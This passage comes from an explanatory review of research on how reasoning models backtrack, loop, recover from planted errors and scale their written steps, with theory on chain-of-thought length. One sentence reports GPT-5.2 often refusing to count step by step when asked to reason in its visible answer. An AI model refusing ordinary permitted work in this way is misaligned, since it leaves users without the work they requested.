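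The backtracks also have to fit the problem. When the researchers paired each problem with the solution to a different one, the models learned almost nothing from reinforcement learning. One model had learned the wording of a backtrack but not how to search. It wrote that 885 was the wrong result and that it would go back to step 2, then reached 933 and wrote that this matched the problem, but its final answer was an expression unrelated to those steps.

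### Changing the first word

Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to change how much a model backtracks without retraining it. They used small models that had learned from both DeepSeek-V3's solutions, which go straight to an answer, and DeepSeek-R1's, which include checking and revision. Which style the small models followed depended heavily on the first word of the chain of thought. The models usually checked and revised their work when the researchers set that word to "Okay" or "Alright", and tended to go straight to an answer when it was set to "To".

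On standard mathematics tests, changing the opening of a model's reasoning altered accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8. Openings that led to checking did better, and they improved performance by up to 60% on arithmetic in an unfamiliar number base. One problem was 66 + 50 in base 7, which is 146. Without a set opening, a model with 8 billion parameters mishandled the carry and answered 116. When its reasoning began with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, then added them again directly in base 7, and got the right answer.

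The same openings made factual answers worse. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, asked for the capital of Greece, answered Athens when its reasoning began with "The". When its reasoning began with "Okay", the model named Athens, alternated between Athens and Thessaloniki for several paragraphs, and finally answered Thessaloniki.

Rechecking helps more with arithmetic than with remembered facts, probably because arithmetic gives the model something to check against. It can do a sum in two ways, and if the results agree, that is good evidence that the answer is right. A model that goes over a remembered fact has nothing new to compare it with, so each pass is another chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

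However, the first word changes the length of the text, the amount of checking and sometimes the method, as well as the amount of backtracking. In the base-7 example, the model that began with "Okay" never had to abandon a failed attempt. The experiment is therefore better evidence about models re-examining their work in general than about models returning to an earlier state in a search.

### Planting faults in a chain of thought

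Backtracking can only help if the model detects that something is wrong. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this by altering traces that had led to correct answers. They used nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and only problems that every model had solved. They cut each trace off at one of five points, changed or added a step there, and had the model that produced the trace continue it eight times.

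In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. The smallest model recovered least well, and early faults were harder to recover from than late ones. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps at different points. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the traces that the smallest model had begun, while the smallest model recovered only 67% of those begun by QwQ.

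Recovery made the traces longer. The table gives the median change across the nine models because Phi-4-reasoning-plus would distort the average. It wrote about five times as much as before even when the inserted step was correct, so something other than recovery must have lengthened its traces.

| Change to the trace | Median change in length |
|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% |
| Wrong step | +16% |
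| Random characters | +18% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% |
| Start of reasoning on another topic | +35% |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Whole trace so far reworded | −37% |

Irrelevant text therefore took much more computation to handle than a wrong step. Rewording the trace lowered accuracy most consistently, even though the content stayed the same. It removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces express doubt, compared with 7% in the reworded ones, and the models continued in the same confident style. As with the first word, the style of the existing text affected how much the models checked their work afterward.

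von Recum and colleagues also tried adding "Wait" after each fault in the logic problems. This raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points when the fault was an early switch to another topic, but by less than one point after a wrong step. The models were already catching most wrong steps without the reminder.

These results look much better than those of Srivastava and colleagues, who found that most corrections in a sample of failed runs introduced new errors. One reason is that von Recum and colleagues used only problems the models could solve. The planted faults were also easy to find because they came just before the model resumed. In a Sudoku, a wrong digit may cause no contradiction until the model has filled several more cells. Even a strong model can have trouble finding where an error began. In a separate test, o3 located the first mistake in 91% of arithmetic traces but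 only 64% of word-sorting traces.

### Proofs longer than those in training

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested how well written searches work as solutions get longer. They generated over 23 million logical statements and a proof search for each one. If a statement is false, the search tries every reasonable option and finds no proof. They trained some models to write out the search, including its backtracks, before judging whether the statement was true, and others to judge immediately from the statement alone. They trained both kinds only on statements whose proof searches were no longer than the median, then tested them on statements that needed longer searches.

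The statements came from four families. The models in the table have 32 billion parameters, except those in the last row, which have 7 billion.

| Type of statement | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | No verdict with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "if … then" | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Whether an item is in a list | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole problems | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

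The first two families are varied and usually have short proofs. The other two are more uniform, and the pigeonhole problems have by far the longest proofs. In those problems, each pigeon can use only certain holes, and the task is to determine whether two pigeons must share a hole.

The large gap in the second row is partly due to a difference between the training and test data. In training, 99% of the "if … then" statements were true, but in the test only 14% were, and the models without traces still tended to answer "true". If true and false statements count equally, the scores are 59% without a trace and between 67% and 70% with one.

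The list problems require only iteration. The model can probably use attention to find a matching item without writing out steps, so a trace mainly adds chances for error.

On the pigeonhole problems, about half of the traces did not reach a verdict within the 32,000-token limit. Those that did were right about 72% of the time, still less often than the verdicts given without a trace. A model that always answered "false" would have scored about 87%, higher than the models scored with or without traces. But without traces, the models recognised all the true statements and 81% of the false ones, so they were not simply answering "false" every time.

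Tong and colleagues also analysed a simpler task, in which a one-layer model has to decide whether two symbols belong to the same chain. With a trace, the model lists the whole chain and has to notice whether the first symbol appears in it. The longer the chain, the less that one symbol contributes to the model's average of the list. For a chain of D symbols and a model of width H (the number of values it uses to represent each symbol), accuracy is at most about

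½ + c√H/D,

where c is a constant. To keep the same accuracy on a chain twice as long, the model must be four times as wide. Without a trace, doubling the width is enough.

*Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a Kempner Institute blog post by two of the researchers, offers this dilution as a reason long traces hurt. The original paper is more cautious, because the models' clearest failure on the pigeonhole problems was not finishing. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of backtracking, since no model learned from the same proofs with the dead ends removed.

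### Deeper searches and longer traces

Only Qin and colleagues and Tong and colleagues compared different problem sizes within a task. Qin and colleagues trained new models for deeper Countdown puzzles and found that greater depth favoured written search. In Tong and colleagues' pigeonhole problems, written search did very badly on long proofs, but the models were tested on statements that needed longer proofs than those in training. The most plausible explanation for these different results is that backtracking becomes more useful as a search gets deeper, provided the model has learned to control a search of that length.

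At a fixed size, the effect of backtracking examples depends on the task. They helped with Sudoku, where a wrong digit eventually causes a contradiction, but lowered scores on Arc 1D, which the models could learn to solve directly. None of these experiments shows that backtracking causes the decline on large problems. To test that, researchers would have to train models on different numbers of backtracks and compare them on the same puzzle at several sizes. Cai and colleagues used puzzles of different sizes (Countdown with four to six numbers and Sudoku with 30 to 60 empty cells), but they report only one overall score for each model and game.

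## When re-examination turns into repetition

To backtrack, a model has to recognise that an attempt has failed and then try something different. If it recognises the failure but doesn't change its approach, the trace starts to repeat itself. Repetition isn't always a fault, though, since iteration and checking both depend on it.

### What counts as a loop

The table uses the earlier search for numbers from the list 9, 7, 5, 3 that add up to 15.

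| Kind of repetition | Example | How researchers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Same operation on new items | "Take 9. Total 9." "Take 7. Total 16." | The wording recurs but the numbers change |
| Re-checking a settled point | Adding 9 and 7 again after getting 16 | Another language model labels each part of the trace |
| Retrying a failed approach | Taking the 7 again right after undoing it | The trace returns to a position it has already rejected |
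| Verbatim loop | "Undo 7. Take 7. Undo 7. Take 7." and so on | A program counts identical stretches of text |

Verbatim loops are the easiest to find. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a trace as looping if some sequence of 30 words or word pieces appears in it at least 20 times. Ordinary iteration rarely meets this criterion, because the numbers differ from line to line. But a row of 49 identical letters contains the same run of 30 letters 20 times, counting overlaps, so a model that correctly copied out such a row could count as looping.

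Retries are harder to find because the model can word each one differently. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) defines a loop as repeatedly resuming from a starting point that the model has already found to be wrong. QwQ's trace in *LongReasonArena*, which kept following the same eight cells to the same dead end, would fit this definition. A 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 83% of its failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems when the software always picked the most likely token, and in 48% when it picked with some randomness. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52% and 38%. Successful attempts may contain such loops too, but these figures don't cover them.

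### Rumination and spirals

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1 usually works through a problem once, reaches an interim answer, and then reconsiders it in a series of mostly shorter cycles. In some cycles the model tries a new approach, and in some it abandons one halfway. In others it goes back over an idea it has already examined, which the researchers call rumination.

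In one problem, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. It found the right answer, 720, in its first pass. In the next cycle it fixed one person's seat and got 240. It was still repeating that calculation in cycle 13, and by cycle 20 it had a third answer, 480. R1 never established in the trace which method was wrong, so later cycles either repeated earlier work or added another answer.

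Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination as the share of five-word sequences in a trace that were repeats. This share rose with the difficulty of the mathematics problem, and there was some evidence that it was higher when the answer was wrong. Length could explain part of this, since any given phrase is more likely to recur in a longer text, and R1 wrote more when it was wrong.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found something similar with computer-generated mathematics problems. R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini all fell from nearly perfect scores to nearly zero as the problems became more complex. The researchers had o4-mini label R1's reasoning traces. In about 38% of the wrong answers at the lowest complexity level, R1 had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Other wrong answers came from "reasoning spirals", in which R1 went from one wrong answer to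 another without reaching the right one.

The 38% figure is more useful because it identifies cases where stopping earlier would have helped, though a model that is nearly perfect at that level gives few wrong answers. The spiral label is less informative because a failed trace that never contained the right answer will usually contain several wrong ones, whatever caused the failure.

Arithmetic mistakes alone don't explain the spirals. On problems about matrices, Sun and colleagues split R1's failed traces into calculations and guesses about the answer. Calculation took up about 65% of the tokens at the first level and less than 40% at the seventh, while the share spent on guessing grew. R1's calculations were more often correct at the higher levels.

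### Long traces in ChomskyBench

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how models' accuracy varies with the length of the input and of their reasoning. Its test, ChomskyBench, has 115 tasks in which a model applies the rules of a formal language or simulates a simple abstract machine step by step. Accuracy dropped sharply as the input strings got longer. The researchers report that Qwen3-235B wrote very long reasoning traces that kept retrying the same failed steps, while o3 wrote moderately long traces and scored highest.

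Long, repetitive traces didn't go with low accuracy across the twelve models. Qwen3-235B produced such traces and was still the second most accurate, solving 23.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.8% for o3. GPT-4o took a fraction of the time and solved 9.6%.

Within each model, longer reasoning time mostly went with lower scores. Harder tasks would produce that pattern even if repetition did no harm. Dong and colleagues also ran their main tests at temperature zero, the setting at which loops are most common. The tasks themselves may also account for some low scores. In their published example, the machine has two conflicting instructions for the same situation, and the model has to work out from the comments which one applies.

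### Which models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 20 attempts per problem at each of six temperatures. All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. At temperature zero, the smallest version of Qwen trained on R1's outputs looped in 76% of its attempts, while a version about twenty times larger looped in 37%.

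OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its attempts, while QwQ-32B, the model whose traces it had learned from, looped in only 4%. A perfect copy would have looped as rarely as QwQ-32B, so the researchers conclude that loops come largely from errors in learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a test meant to provoke loops. Its 700 tasks include long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi and route planning, and models are told to write out every step. The researchers count repeated sentences separately from repeated digits, which count as a loop once they run past 500 tokens. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model looped.

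| Model | Sentences, temperature 0.1 | Sentences, 0.6 | Sentences, 1.0 | Digits, 0.1 | Digits, 0.6 | Digits, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4 | 44.9 | 3.9 | 30.6 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4 | 36.0 | 2.2 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 38.1 | 24.3 | 18.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50.2 | 24.8 | 18.9 |

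Sentence loops occur mainly in reasoning models and become much rarer at higher temperatures. Digit loops occur in both reasoning and non-reasoning models and are harder to get rid of. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking on and default settings, had sentence loops on only 0.3% of the tasks.

Some of the digit loops may be correct answers. One published task is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which can break the 500-token rule.

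A published route-planning task has a worse fault, which is that it has no solution. The model must get from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9), changing one coordinate by one at each move, without visiting any other point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of three. Every move changes the sum by one, so every route must pass through a point where the sum is three, which is forbidden. Duan and colleagues attribute sentence loops to an impasse, in which a model can't find a solution but doesn't stop, and an impossible puzzle guarantees an impasse. In a trace they published from a different puzzle, a model writes that "there is no solution, but the problem says there is one".

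### Why a familiar step wins

One proposed cause of repetition is that text already in a model's context makes similar text more likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) using software tools. When a tool call fails, the surrounding program normally adds the failed call and its error message to the context. In a choice between four possible calls, this raised the probability of repeating the failed one from 6% to 54%, although we would expect it to lower that probability.

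To find out whether the models had misunderstood the error message, Gumaan replaced it with a reply that indicated neither success nor failure. Most of the effect remained, and the mere presence of the failed call accounted for 83% of it. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help, perhaps because the instruction had to name the call again. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. These models are tiny by current standards, and the copied text had a weaker effect on the larger ones.

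Copying explains why a loop continues better than why it starts. Pipis and colleagues suggest that models start to loop when the right next step is hard to learn and an easy, familiar one is also available. Suppose that training examples take the easy step with probability p. Otherwise they take the right one of n steps, but the model can't tell which that is. The training then leads it to give the easy step probability p and each of the others

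(1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and five other options, the easy step has a probability of 30% and each of the others 14%. The examples make progress 70% of the time, but a model that always picks the most likely step never makes progress.

The researchers tested this with a graph in which a start node leads to a junction with five branches, only one of which ends at the goal. They trained a model with about 85 million parameters on walks that took a step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise returned to the start. Returning is easy to learn because the model only has to copy the start node, but choosing the right branch is hard because it has to trace the route before writing its first step, the difficulty that lookahead measures.

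At temperature zero, the trained model kept going back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the researchers shortened each branch from four steps to two, keeping the number of branches the same, the model learned to choose correctly and stopped looping. This is direct evidence that a longer problem can produce loops by making the right step harder to learn.

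A second version shows that loops can also start when no step is hard to learn. Its training walks picked a branch at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if it was the wrong one. The model should have learned to give each branch a 20% chance, but it learned slightly uneven chances and tended to favour the same branch on later visits. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Always picking the most likely branch turned this small bias into a loop.

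Once a model starts looping, it can become more likely to continue. Pipis and colleagues added looping walks to the training data for the first version, one in every thousand examples. This made no noticeable difference early in a walk, but after the model had returned to the start several times, the probability that it would return again climbed toward 100%.

### Whether breaking the loop restores the answer

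Breaking loops should produce more right answers if the loops cause wrong ones, but should save tokens and little else if they are only a symptom. The graph experiments include both cases. The table gives the model's accuracy with and without randomness. In the second row, the training walks sometimes took a wrong branch before trying again.

| Training walks | Temperature zero | With randomness |
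|---|---|---|
| Random returns, never a wrong branch | 5.5% | about 20% |
| Random returns, sometimes a wrong branch | near 0% | about 72% |
| Random branch, return only from a wrong end | 44% | about 99% |
| As above, but favouring untried branches | 100% | near 100% |

In the third row, the loop clearly caused the failure. The model could follow every branch and only needed to stop choosing the same one. In the first row, the loop was mostly a symptom, since without it the model still couldn't tell which branch was right and did no better than chance. In the second row, the loop was partly a cause and partly a symptom. Randomness let the model try other branches, but its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's and often ran out of tokens.

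The last row suggests a better remedy than adding randomness. When the training walks slightly favoured untried branches, the model learned to keep track of what it had tried and searched systematically even at temperature zero.

There is less evidence for real models. Pipis and colleagues took a trace in which OpenThinker3-1.5B had got stuck and gave the text before the final loop to QwQ-32B, the smaller model's teacher. QwQ continued without looping and made substantial progress, even at temperature zero, so the text didn't force a loop. The smaller model had apparently failed to learn the next step, and interrupting it might not have helped, though this is only one trace.

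Most attempts to stop loops report fewer loops and don't show whether the interrupted traces then reached the right answer:

- Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction to conclude when a model began to loop. For digit loops, 58% to 80% of traces then finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. They didn't report how many of the answers were right.
- *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) made small edits inside four models, which reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new attempts. The paper warns that an answer without repetition can still be incomplete or wrong.
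- *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) corrected the attention of five models on prompts designed to make them loop. Loops became rarer in all five, by as much as 16 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary problems hardly changed. That shows the correction is safe, but not that it rescues failed attempts.

Gumaan's experiments show more directly that, at least in small models, repetition can increase without affecting success. Deleting the failed call and starting again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake, but its success rate on the tasks stayed the same.

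Most re-checking also seems to waste tokens. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites a large analysis by Long and colleagues, who found that checks meant to confirm a result rarely caught errors, and that suppressing these checks cut token use by 20.3%.

Catching a loop early is difficult too. Duan and colleagues found that models usually start repeating ideas before they repeat the same words. They trained a detector on the models' internal numbers, and it typically gave a warning more than 1,300 tokens ahead. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it caught 74% of sentence loops but also raised an alarm on 24% of normal traces. If one trace in twenty looped, there would be about six false alarms for every correct one, so interrupting on every alarm would mostly cut off normal reasoning.

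Verbatim loops can't explain much of the decline in strong models at normal settings, since those models rarely loop even on tasks designed to cause looping. Loops also don't fit the results of Apple's puzzle study, where the reasoning models wrote less once the puzzles became too large. But they may have affected Apple's check at temperature zero, where R1 failed every eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, because lowering the temperature could itself have caused loops.

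## How many written steps a problem needs and how many models spend

A looping model writes too much, but Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that reasoning models wrote less once a puzzle passed a certain size, even though they were well below their output limits. This could explain the fall in accuracy if large problems need more steps than the models write. Theorists have proved how many steps some tasks need, and other researchers have counted the tokens that models write as problems grow.

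### What one token can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token with a single pass through their layers. Each layer can use only the results of the layers before it, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on one another in sequence in one pass, however long the input is.

Within a layer, the model works on all positions at once. It can check in a single pass whether a list contains a zero, because each entry can be checked independently. Tracking a ball under one of five cups through 500 swaps is harder, because the effect of each swap depends on where the previous ones left the ball.

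Complexity theorists express this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. It contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with majority gates, a fixed depth, and a size that grows only polynomially with the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them inside this class. The cup problem lies outside it if, as most theorists believe, TC⁰ is smaller than another class called NC¹.

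Written steps relax the limit by giving the model more passes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the limit relaxes for different numbers of steps.

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need about log n bits of memory |
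| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The last two rows follow from a proof that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. The transformer can't overwrite earlier text, so it records each step as a new token containing the symbol written and the direction the machine moved. To read the tape, it adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then uses attention to retrieve the latest symbol written there.

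In principle, a model can backtrack or do any other computation while only adding to its text. The proof assumes that attention always retrieves the latest entry, but Wang and Sun found that models from 2025 often retrieved an outdated value.

The limits in the table assume that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text length. The positive results also assume that attention divides its weight evenly among the top-scoring positions, that each position attends only to earlier ones, and that the model can rescale selected parts of its internal numbers. This rescaling is a slight change to the usual design. Some differences between rows depend on unproved conjectures, such as the one about TC⁰ and NC¹. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical for a large model.

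### Steps that no method can avoid

A proof that n steps are enough doesn't rule out a method that needs far fewer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some tasks no such method exists. The simplest is parity, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A model can solve it by writing the parity of the first digit, then of the first two, and so on. The paper proves that any chain of thought that solves parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string.

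The proof uses a simplified kind of attention in which each operation looks only at the position with the highest score. The researchers fix some of the string's digits so that the model attends to those. Each written token can then depend on only a limited number of the remaining digits. If the chain is much shorter than the string, some digit affects none of its tokens. Flipping that digit changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong in one of the two cases.

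Finding the median of a list and multiplying two numbers also need chains that grow at least in proportion to the input. For multiplying two N-digit numbers, the researchers constructed a chain of about N log N steps, while the method taught in schools takes about N². For numbers with a thousand binary digits, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. A chain that is far too short for the school method can therefore be long enough for the faster one.

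These bounds apply to the hardest inputs of each length and assume that the numbers of layers and attention operations stay fixed as inputs grow. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether models with a more realistic kind of attention could learn to use much shorter chains. Their experiments suggest that chains can be shortened somewhat. Small transformers trained on strings of up to 500 digits could still compute parity when their chains contained only every second or third step, but not when the steps were much sparser. Replacing the steps with a row of dots helped much less, so the content of the steps mattered as well as the extra passes through the model.

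Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, reached similar bounds from a different assumption. They suppose that if we cut the text at any point, only a fixed amount of information can cross the cut each time the model produces a token. Under this assumption, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input for three tasks:

- deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros;
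- finding two numbers in a list that, added to the last one, give a multiple of a chosen number;
- deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

A fourth task needs fewer steps. If every entry in a list points to another entry and the model has to follow ten pointers, ten tokens are enough, even if the list has a thousand entries. The number of steps needed depends on how many pointers the model has to follow rather than on the length of the list, because attention can retrieve the next entry directly.

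### GPT-5.2 with and without written steps

Tomlinson and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2 on the first three tasks, with inputs based on sizes from 5 to 101 and 500 problems per size. With reasoning off, accuracy quickly fell to the level of random guessing. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and the number of tokens the model used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. On some other tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list or deciding whether two strings were equal, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect even with reasoning off.

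The failure at comparing ones and zeros is surprising because Dai and Fan found that GPT-5.2 can count 113 identical letters with reasoning off. A likely explanation is that a model can get the length of a uniform string partly from its token positions, but has to leave out the zeros to count the ones in a mixed string.

The researchers also switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer, within a word limit. Limits of 50 and 100 words only partly closed the accuracy gap on the number-matching and graph tasks. With a limit of 200 words, accuracy was nearly perfect at the largest size. The model's internal reasoning had used considerably more tokens, so the amount a model writes by default is a poor estimate of how much a problem needs.

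On the task of comparing ones and zeros, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step in its visible answer or jumped to a wrong total, but it solved the same problems with internal reasoning on. The theorems establish only that a suitable sequence of steps exists for a transformer with the right parameters. Training may not find those parameters, and a model that can carry out the steps may not do so when asked.

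### Learning long procedures from short examples

Training data contains far more short solutions than long ones, so a model can write long solutions reliably only if it can assemble them from steps it learned in short ones. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) prove that this is possible when each next token depends only on the last c tokens. A reasoning trace is then a path through a graph whose nodes are sequences of c tokens, and a model that has learned every link between nodes can combine those links into paths that were not in its training data.

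If the network has E links, an average of at most E/ε random training examples is enough to include every link in a share 1 − ε of all routes. With 10,000 links, 200,000 examples would cover 95% of the routes, however many routes there are. Another theorem implies that, for a suitably arranged network with 100 different tokens and c = 4, routes of at most 9 steps together include every link, although the longest route has at least 388 steps.

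The theorems assume that the examples are a uniform random sample of all routes and that no route passes through the same point twice. Backtracking can easily break the second condition. Suppose a trace returns to "Total 9" and the last c tokens are the same as on an earlier visit. A model that uses only those tokens has no record of which options it has already tried, and may take the same one again. To avoid this, the trace has to restate the failed options along with the total.

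To test whether restating the current state helps, Nadgir and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve equations. One version wrote out the new equation after every operation and got 97.3% right. Another wrote only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", and got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a version that answered without any reasoning. So a list of correct-looking steps is not enough if the model has to work out the current state from all of them.

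Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 12 operations, the length of the longest training problems, and then fell substantially. The theorem implies that the gain should extend further, but longer equations probably contain transitions that were absent from the shorter training equations.

Restating the equation also made the model more sensitive to interference. When the researchers replaced 30% of its operations with random ones, the version that restated the equation every time got 190 answers right, and the version that never did got 428. The random operations didn't change the correct answer, because the model could undo them, but a mistake in writing the new equation carried over into every later one. The version that never restated the equation was less affected because its answers depended less on its steps. Even without interference, 16.6% of its correct answers came after incorrect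 reasoning.

One test separates the content of a trace from its length. The model read stories and had to track where several people believed certain objects were.

| What the model wrote before answering | Typical length (tokens) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each event, followed by the full current state | 852 | 86.6% |
| Only the sentences that mattered | 38 | 69.4% |
| Each event and the local change it caused | 648 | 43.8% |

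The shortest traces did much better than the second-longest, so counting tokens can't by itself show whether a model has written enough.

Larger models seem to keep much of the information they need in their recent text. When Qwen3-14B could attend only to the question and its latest 400 tokens, it kept 75% of its usual accuracy on a set of ordinary mathematics problems, even though correct solutions averaged over 4,000 tokens. With 400 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead of the latest ones, it kept 2%. A long search, however, may have to return to a decision made thousands of tokens ago, and a model limited to its latest 400 tokens could do that only if the trace had kept repeating the decision.

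### Why the difficulty of a puzzle does not settle the matter

Until recently, people who argued that hard puzzles must need exponentially many written steps, making failure on large ones inevitable, usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. The hypothesis is that every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest problems, for some fixed c above zero.

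In October 2026, OpenAI proved this false, and a computer has checked the proof. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which one of its internal Claude models found. In OpenAI's method, the exponent grows roughly like n log log n/√(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of n.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains how much this changes. Results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true. The new method also doesn't help with some hard problems, such as choosing numbers that add up to a target, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best known methods still take about 2ⁿᐟ² steps for n numbers, and splitting the list into two groups takes roughly as many.

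The refutation also doesn't reduce the work of solving real puzzles. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the faster version of OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

A weaker argument holds if P does not equal NP, which most theorists expect but no one has proved. In that case, no chain of thought whose length is polynomial in the input can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, as Tomlinson and colleagues note. But a length that is more than polynomial can still be much less than exponential, and the argument is about the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, so it can't tell us how many steps a particular 9 × 9 Sudoku needs. For most puzzles in the experiments, the practical question is therefore how many steps a known method would take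 and whether the model writes that many.

### Tokens spent on larger grammars and grids

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues) compares how many steps models write with how many a known method needs. The study appeared in July 2026, but it tested the models in April and May 2025. Each model received a set of rules for building strings of symbols and had to decide whether the rules could produce a given string. The sets contained up to 500 rules of each of two kinds, and the strings had up to 50 symbols.

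A standard program solves this by considering every stretch of the string and every place to split it. The work grows in proportion to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols takes 125 times as much work as one of 10. The models' token use grew much more slowly, peaked at about a tenth of the token limit, and then fell as the strings got longer.

The best model, o3, got 70.4% of its answers right overall, where guessing would give 50%. All the models fell to near chance on the largest sets of rules. The cube is only a guide to how much the models should have written, since it describes the program's worst-case running time. Many random strings are easier to reject. For example, if no two neighbouring symbols can combine under any rule, the answer is immediately "no". But a model that had found such shortcuts should have stayed accurate while writing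 less, and these models did not stay accurate.

To find out what changed, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the traces of three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from features such as the string's length. This shift came at about the length where token use peaked. Petty and colleagues conclude that o3 and o4-mini must also have started guessing, because those models' token use followed a similar curve. That is plausible, but the researchers could not check it without access to the two models' traces.

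Models do not always reduce their effort as problems grow. In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) gave four reasoning models Tents puzzles, the tent-placing game that Berdoz and colleagues also used. Most were puzzles from the game's easy setting, which a conventional program can solve in time proportional to the size of the grid. On the puzzles they solved, R1 and o3-mini used more tokens as the grid grew, roughly in line with the number of cells. None of the models solved a grid of more than 100 cells.

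Only o3-mini wrote less on larger grids, after a peak at around 100 cells. The other models failed without any such drop, so writing less can't be a general explanation for failure on this puzzle. With its reasoning effort raised, o3-mini solved larger grids, up to 10 × 10, but it also used more tokens on small grids it could already solve.

### The gain from higher reasoning effort

A newer test shows a much larger benefit from reasoning effort. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and in the main test the model had to give all its moves in one reply. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

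| Reasoning effort | Puzzles solved (of 300) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3% |
| Low | 7 | 2.3% |
| Medium | 28 | 9.3% |
| High | 62 | 20.7% |
| Extra high | 81 | 27.0% |

The 81-fold improvement is an imprecise figure because the model solved only one puzzle at the lowest setting. If it had solved two, the same final score would have been a 40-fold improvement. The score clearly rose, though, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar rise, from 0.3% without extended thinking to 27.3% with it.

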